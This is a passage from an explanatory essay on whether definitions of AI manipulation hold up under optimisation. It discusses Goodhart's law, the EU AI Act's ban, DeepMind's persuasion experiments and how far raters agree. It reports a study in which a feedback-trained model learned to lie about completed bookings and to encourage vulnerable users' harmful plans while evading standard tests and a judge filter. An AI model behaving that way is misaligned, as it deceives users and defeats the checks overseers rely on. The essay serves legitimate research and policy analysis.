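| Pushy | 4 | 25 | £6.00 | £2.00 |
| Very pushy | 8 | 45 | £7.00 | −£1.00 |
| False friend | 0 | 50 | £6.50 | £6.50 |

Before the fine, firms use only the first three scripts, and each extra warning goes with five more regretful customers in 100. No firm uses the last one, the false-friend script, in which the seller pretends to be fond of the customer, because the very pushy script earns more. After the fine, the false-friend script earns the most. If all firms switch to it, warnings disappear but half the customers regret buying.

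A measure can also mislead when nobody tries to get round it. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a chatbot, each of which manipulates users in 10 per cent of conversations, and an auditor checks 50 conversations from each. There is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one version will show no more than one manipulative conversation, an apparent rate of 2 per cent or less. The version with the best result will still manipulate users in 10 per cent of conversations if the developer releases it. A second audit on new conversations would probably reveal this mistake, whereas recounting the warnings would not reveal the false friends.

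The regulator could instead fine firms £12 for each customer who regrets buying. The plain script would then earn the most, at £3.40 a call, and the false friend would earn only 50p. Regret is a better proxy for manipulation than warnings are, but a firm might still try to prevent regret without manipulating less, perhaps by persuading customers that they had wanted the product all along.

Goodhart's law is an observation about proxies, and it does not prove that no definition of manipulation can last. A proof would have to show that every definition leaves a gap between its wording and what people mean, and that somebody can find the gap and benefit from it. The law does give regulators good reason to expect such gaps in simple measures and to plan for revisions.

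### The European Union's definition

Legislators can try to avoid gaps by using general terms. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. In the wording that a law firm's page, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, reproduces, the article prohibits a system if:

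- it deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- their objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
- this causes people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- it does so in a way that causes somebody "significant harm", or is "reasonably likely" to.

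Because the article names no particular tactic, a firm can't escape it just by inventing a new one. But somebody has to decide what is material, appreciable, reasonably likely and significant, and the article gives no figure for any of them. It also uses the word "manipulative" without explaining it. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says on its page *Prohibited practices* that applying the article requires assessing each case. The article is therefore not a formalisation, for the same reason that the FTC's test of unfair injury is not one.

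In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions. Under these, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to keep it from manipulating people in harmful ways. Examples include safeguards, restrictions on use and user controls, but how much is enough again depends on the case.

The EU AI Act doesn't define "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines describe them, based on the Act's text, as covert and able to bypass a person's rational defences. But an explanatory passage of the Act extends the ban to techniques that people know about and can't resist. An assessor therefore can't clear a system just by showing that its users knew what it was doing.

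Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, asked for more exact terms while the Act was still a draft. Their definition of an informed decision has four parts: comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. This makes the Act's ban on manipulative techniques that impair informed decisions circular, because an informed decision is partly defined by the absence of manipulation. The circularity need not be harmful, because the other three parts can settle many cases.

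They also warned that a law about behaviour could miss a system that changes people's desires now but their behaviour only much later. The final article still refers to behaviour. If Bob's campaign led Ahmed to make a harmful decision, an assessor could apply the article, but would have to trace that decision back through a year of small changes in Ahmed's desires.

### Measuring manipulation by language models

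According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover scientific research on how people respond to deceptive AI, and several groups have done such research. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind on its model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either talked to the model, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side.

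In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent information. Afterwards they asked participants for their opinions again and gave them a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

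The researchers used a second language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. It detected at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when they had asked for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on people's policy opinions or actions. Both were more effective than the cards on three of the four measures.

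Counting cues is therefore a poor way to predict a model's influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion, and maligning other groups with larger ones, but this may not be cause and effect. The model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. A change of opinion is also a poor measure of manipulation, because people may change their minds for good reasons. The researchers therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy".

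Effects also varied by country, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries showed significant differences. A definition that required a changed decision might therefore classify the same message as manipulative in Delhi but not in Leeds. Even within one country, an experiment measures effects on a group. If 30 in 100 people sign a petition after reading the cards and 40 in 100 sign after talking to the model, the model has produced about ten extra signatures, but nobody can tell which signers would otherwise have refused.

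### How far do raters agree?

DeepMind's automated judge was right about 94.8 per cent of clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched people's labels only 57.3 per cent of the time. Experts then labelled a few of these harder replies, and their agreement with other raters was measured using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They scored 0.15 with the automated judge and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, with ordinary people.

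Other studies used more typical cases. In *SELF-PERCEPT (2025)*, five students decided whether dialogues contained manipulation. Raters in *But what is your honest answer? (2025)* chose the more manipulative of two AI responses. In *The Hidden Puppet Master (2026)*, two trained raters scored whole conversations from 1 to 5, and *CogManip (2026)* compared people's scores with an AI judge's.

| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
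|---|---|---|
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Whether a dialogue is manipulative | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 (again, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) |
| *But what is your honest answer?* | Which response is more manipulative | 59%, with 60% expected by chance |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | 17 conversations, from 1 to 5 | Same score for 35%, alpha 0.61 |
| *CogManip* | 1,680 dialogues, people against an AI judge | Correlation 0.46, after adjusting for how each person used the scale |

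Raters chose the response that researchers had provoked, rather than the ordinary one, 72 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random at that rate would both choose the provoked response in 52 per cent of pairs and both reject it in 8 per cent, so they would agree on 60 per cent. The raters could tell the two kinds of response apart on average, but their 60 per cent agreement on individual pairs was no higher than this chance level.

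Disagreement between raters limits how well any definition can match their judgements. If two raters give opposite answers in 41 per cent of cases, a yes-or-no definition can match only one of them in those cases, so its average agreement with them can't exceed about 80 per cent. A graded definition might do better, since the trained raters' alpha of 0.61 suggests that their scores were often close when they differed. Reflexivity isn't needed to explain any of these results, because the raters disagreed without anyone having trained a model to satisfy their definition.

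### Training a model against a judge

To see whether a measure of manipulation is durable, researchers have to train a system against it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and repeated the process.

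Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to please users. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a technical error stopped it from booking a ticket, it claimed to have succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in that weather.

In another version of the therapy-like conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice. Descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, so an auditor who used only those tests would have missed the problem.

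Williams and colleagues then added a judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried asking it a general question about harm, giving it written principles and using a five-point scale. They also tried training the model to avoid the rejected replies instead of just discarding them. The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best. With the judge, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to steer users away from booking. In the therapy conversations, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases the judge let through.

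The booking result looks similar to the switch to the false friend in the phone sales example. GPT-4o-mini also gave most of the scores for particular kinds of harm, so it seems to have been able to recognise this steering when asked about it specifically. The judge may therefore have failed partly because of the question it was asked, and not because of a limit on what a judge can detect. The experiment shows that one judge failed as a filter in some settings, but it doesn't show how real users would respond or what a judge with a better definition could do.

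Nobody seems to have published a direct follow-up with real users. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL (2026)* studies the broader problem of models exploiting flaws in their scoring, and reports that realistic monitors do worse during training than their accuracy beforehand would suggest.

### Three explanations for a failure

Suppose a definition of manipulation matches people's judgement in 90 per cent of conversations when a company adopts it as a training target, but in only 60 per cent a year later. The definition may have been a poor proxy, and the company's system may have learned to manipulate people in ways it misses. The new conversations may be harder cases, on which people disagree. Or a year of exposure to the definition may have changed what people count as manipulation.

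An experiment could separate these explanations:

1. Before anyone uses the definition, collect several hundred conversations, ask people to judge them, and set them aside.
2. Train one model to satisfy the definition and a similar one without it, and collect new conversations from both.
3. Assign another group of people at random to one of two versions of a chat service for several months. One version explains the definition and labels conversations by it, and the other doesn't.
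4. Ask everyone to judge the old and the new conversations, and tell them all the relevant facts, including what each speaker was trying to achieve.

| Explanation | Old conversations | New conversations from the model trained on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Poor proxy | People still agree with the definition | People agree with each other, but not with the definition |
| Raters who disagree | People disagree wherever they did at the start | People disagree with each other, whichever service they used |
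| A concept that moved | People who saw the definition give different verdicts from those who didn't | The same difference may appear |

The old conversations matter most for testing the last explanation. They haven't changed, so if the two groups now judge them differently, the service must have changed how people judge. If both groups' judgements had changed in the same way, the cause might be something else, such as a news scandal. Telling everyone the facts prevents another mistake, because learning of a hidden aim may change people's verdicts without changing what they mean by "manipulation".

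Nobody seems to have run this comparison, though researchers have done parts of it. Williams and colleagues trained models against a judge, but their users were simulated and no group of people judged the same conversations again later. DeepMind compared raters but did not train a model against their ratings. The labels in the DISARM experiment changed the conversations, so the two groups weren't judging the same thing. The existing evidence suggests that the proxy was poor in the booking case and that raters disagreed in the rating studies, but it doesn't show that measuring manipulation has changed what people mean by it.

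Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the change was for the better. People who had lived with the definition might have become better at noticing manipulation, or they might have learned to overlook whatever it left out.

### Should definitions keep changing?

If definitions become less useful as people optimise against them, one response is to keep revising them. De Unánue and Sobrino, who have long experience with predictive models in government, defend a similar policy for those models. They cite a clinic that predicts which HIV patients will stop treatment. Staff contact the patients at risk, which changes what happens to them, and the next model is trained on the results. They conclude that institutions should stay continually involved instead of looking for an equilibrium. They would test each model on later data and judge it by whether it improves on what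 the institution does now. Live theory recommends something similar for concepts such as deception.

Regulators could revise a definition of manipulation in the same way, by adding the false friend to the list once they notice it. But if firms need a month to find a new tactic and regulators need a year to ban it, customers will be unprotected for most of the year.

A more serious objection is that a system could steer the revision. Franklin and colleagues point out that a system that learns people's preferences adjusts how it treats them, which changes their behaviour and in turn their preferences. Suppose a panel of users reviews the limit on sales pressure every year and sets it at the level most people find acceptable. The limit starts at 20 on a scale of 100. A sales system always stays just within it, and people get used to the pressure, so each year they accept 10 per cent more. After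 ten reviews the limit is about 52. Every review measures people's views correctly and no single change is large, but people in the first year would have rejected the result.

Judging a system by whether it improves on current practice doesn't prevent this, because the system helps to create that practice. De Unánue and Sobrino let the people affected choose the aims, but this protects them only if the system hasn't already shaped their aims.

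The regulator could let the panel add new tactics but not raise the limit. She could also recruit people who have never used the system and ask them to judge a fixed set of old conversations every year. If regular users had become more tolerant of those conversations than non-users, that would be a warning. This check would become harder as more people used the system, since even people who avoided it would have friends who used it.

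A fixed standard would also block good changes. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, nearly all preferred to tell them. A definition of deception tied to the standards of 1961 would have continued to permit doctors to withhold the diagnosis. A rule that standards may only become stricter would have allowed this change, but a system could exploit that rule too, for example by persuading people that a rival's honest warnings are manipulation.
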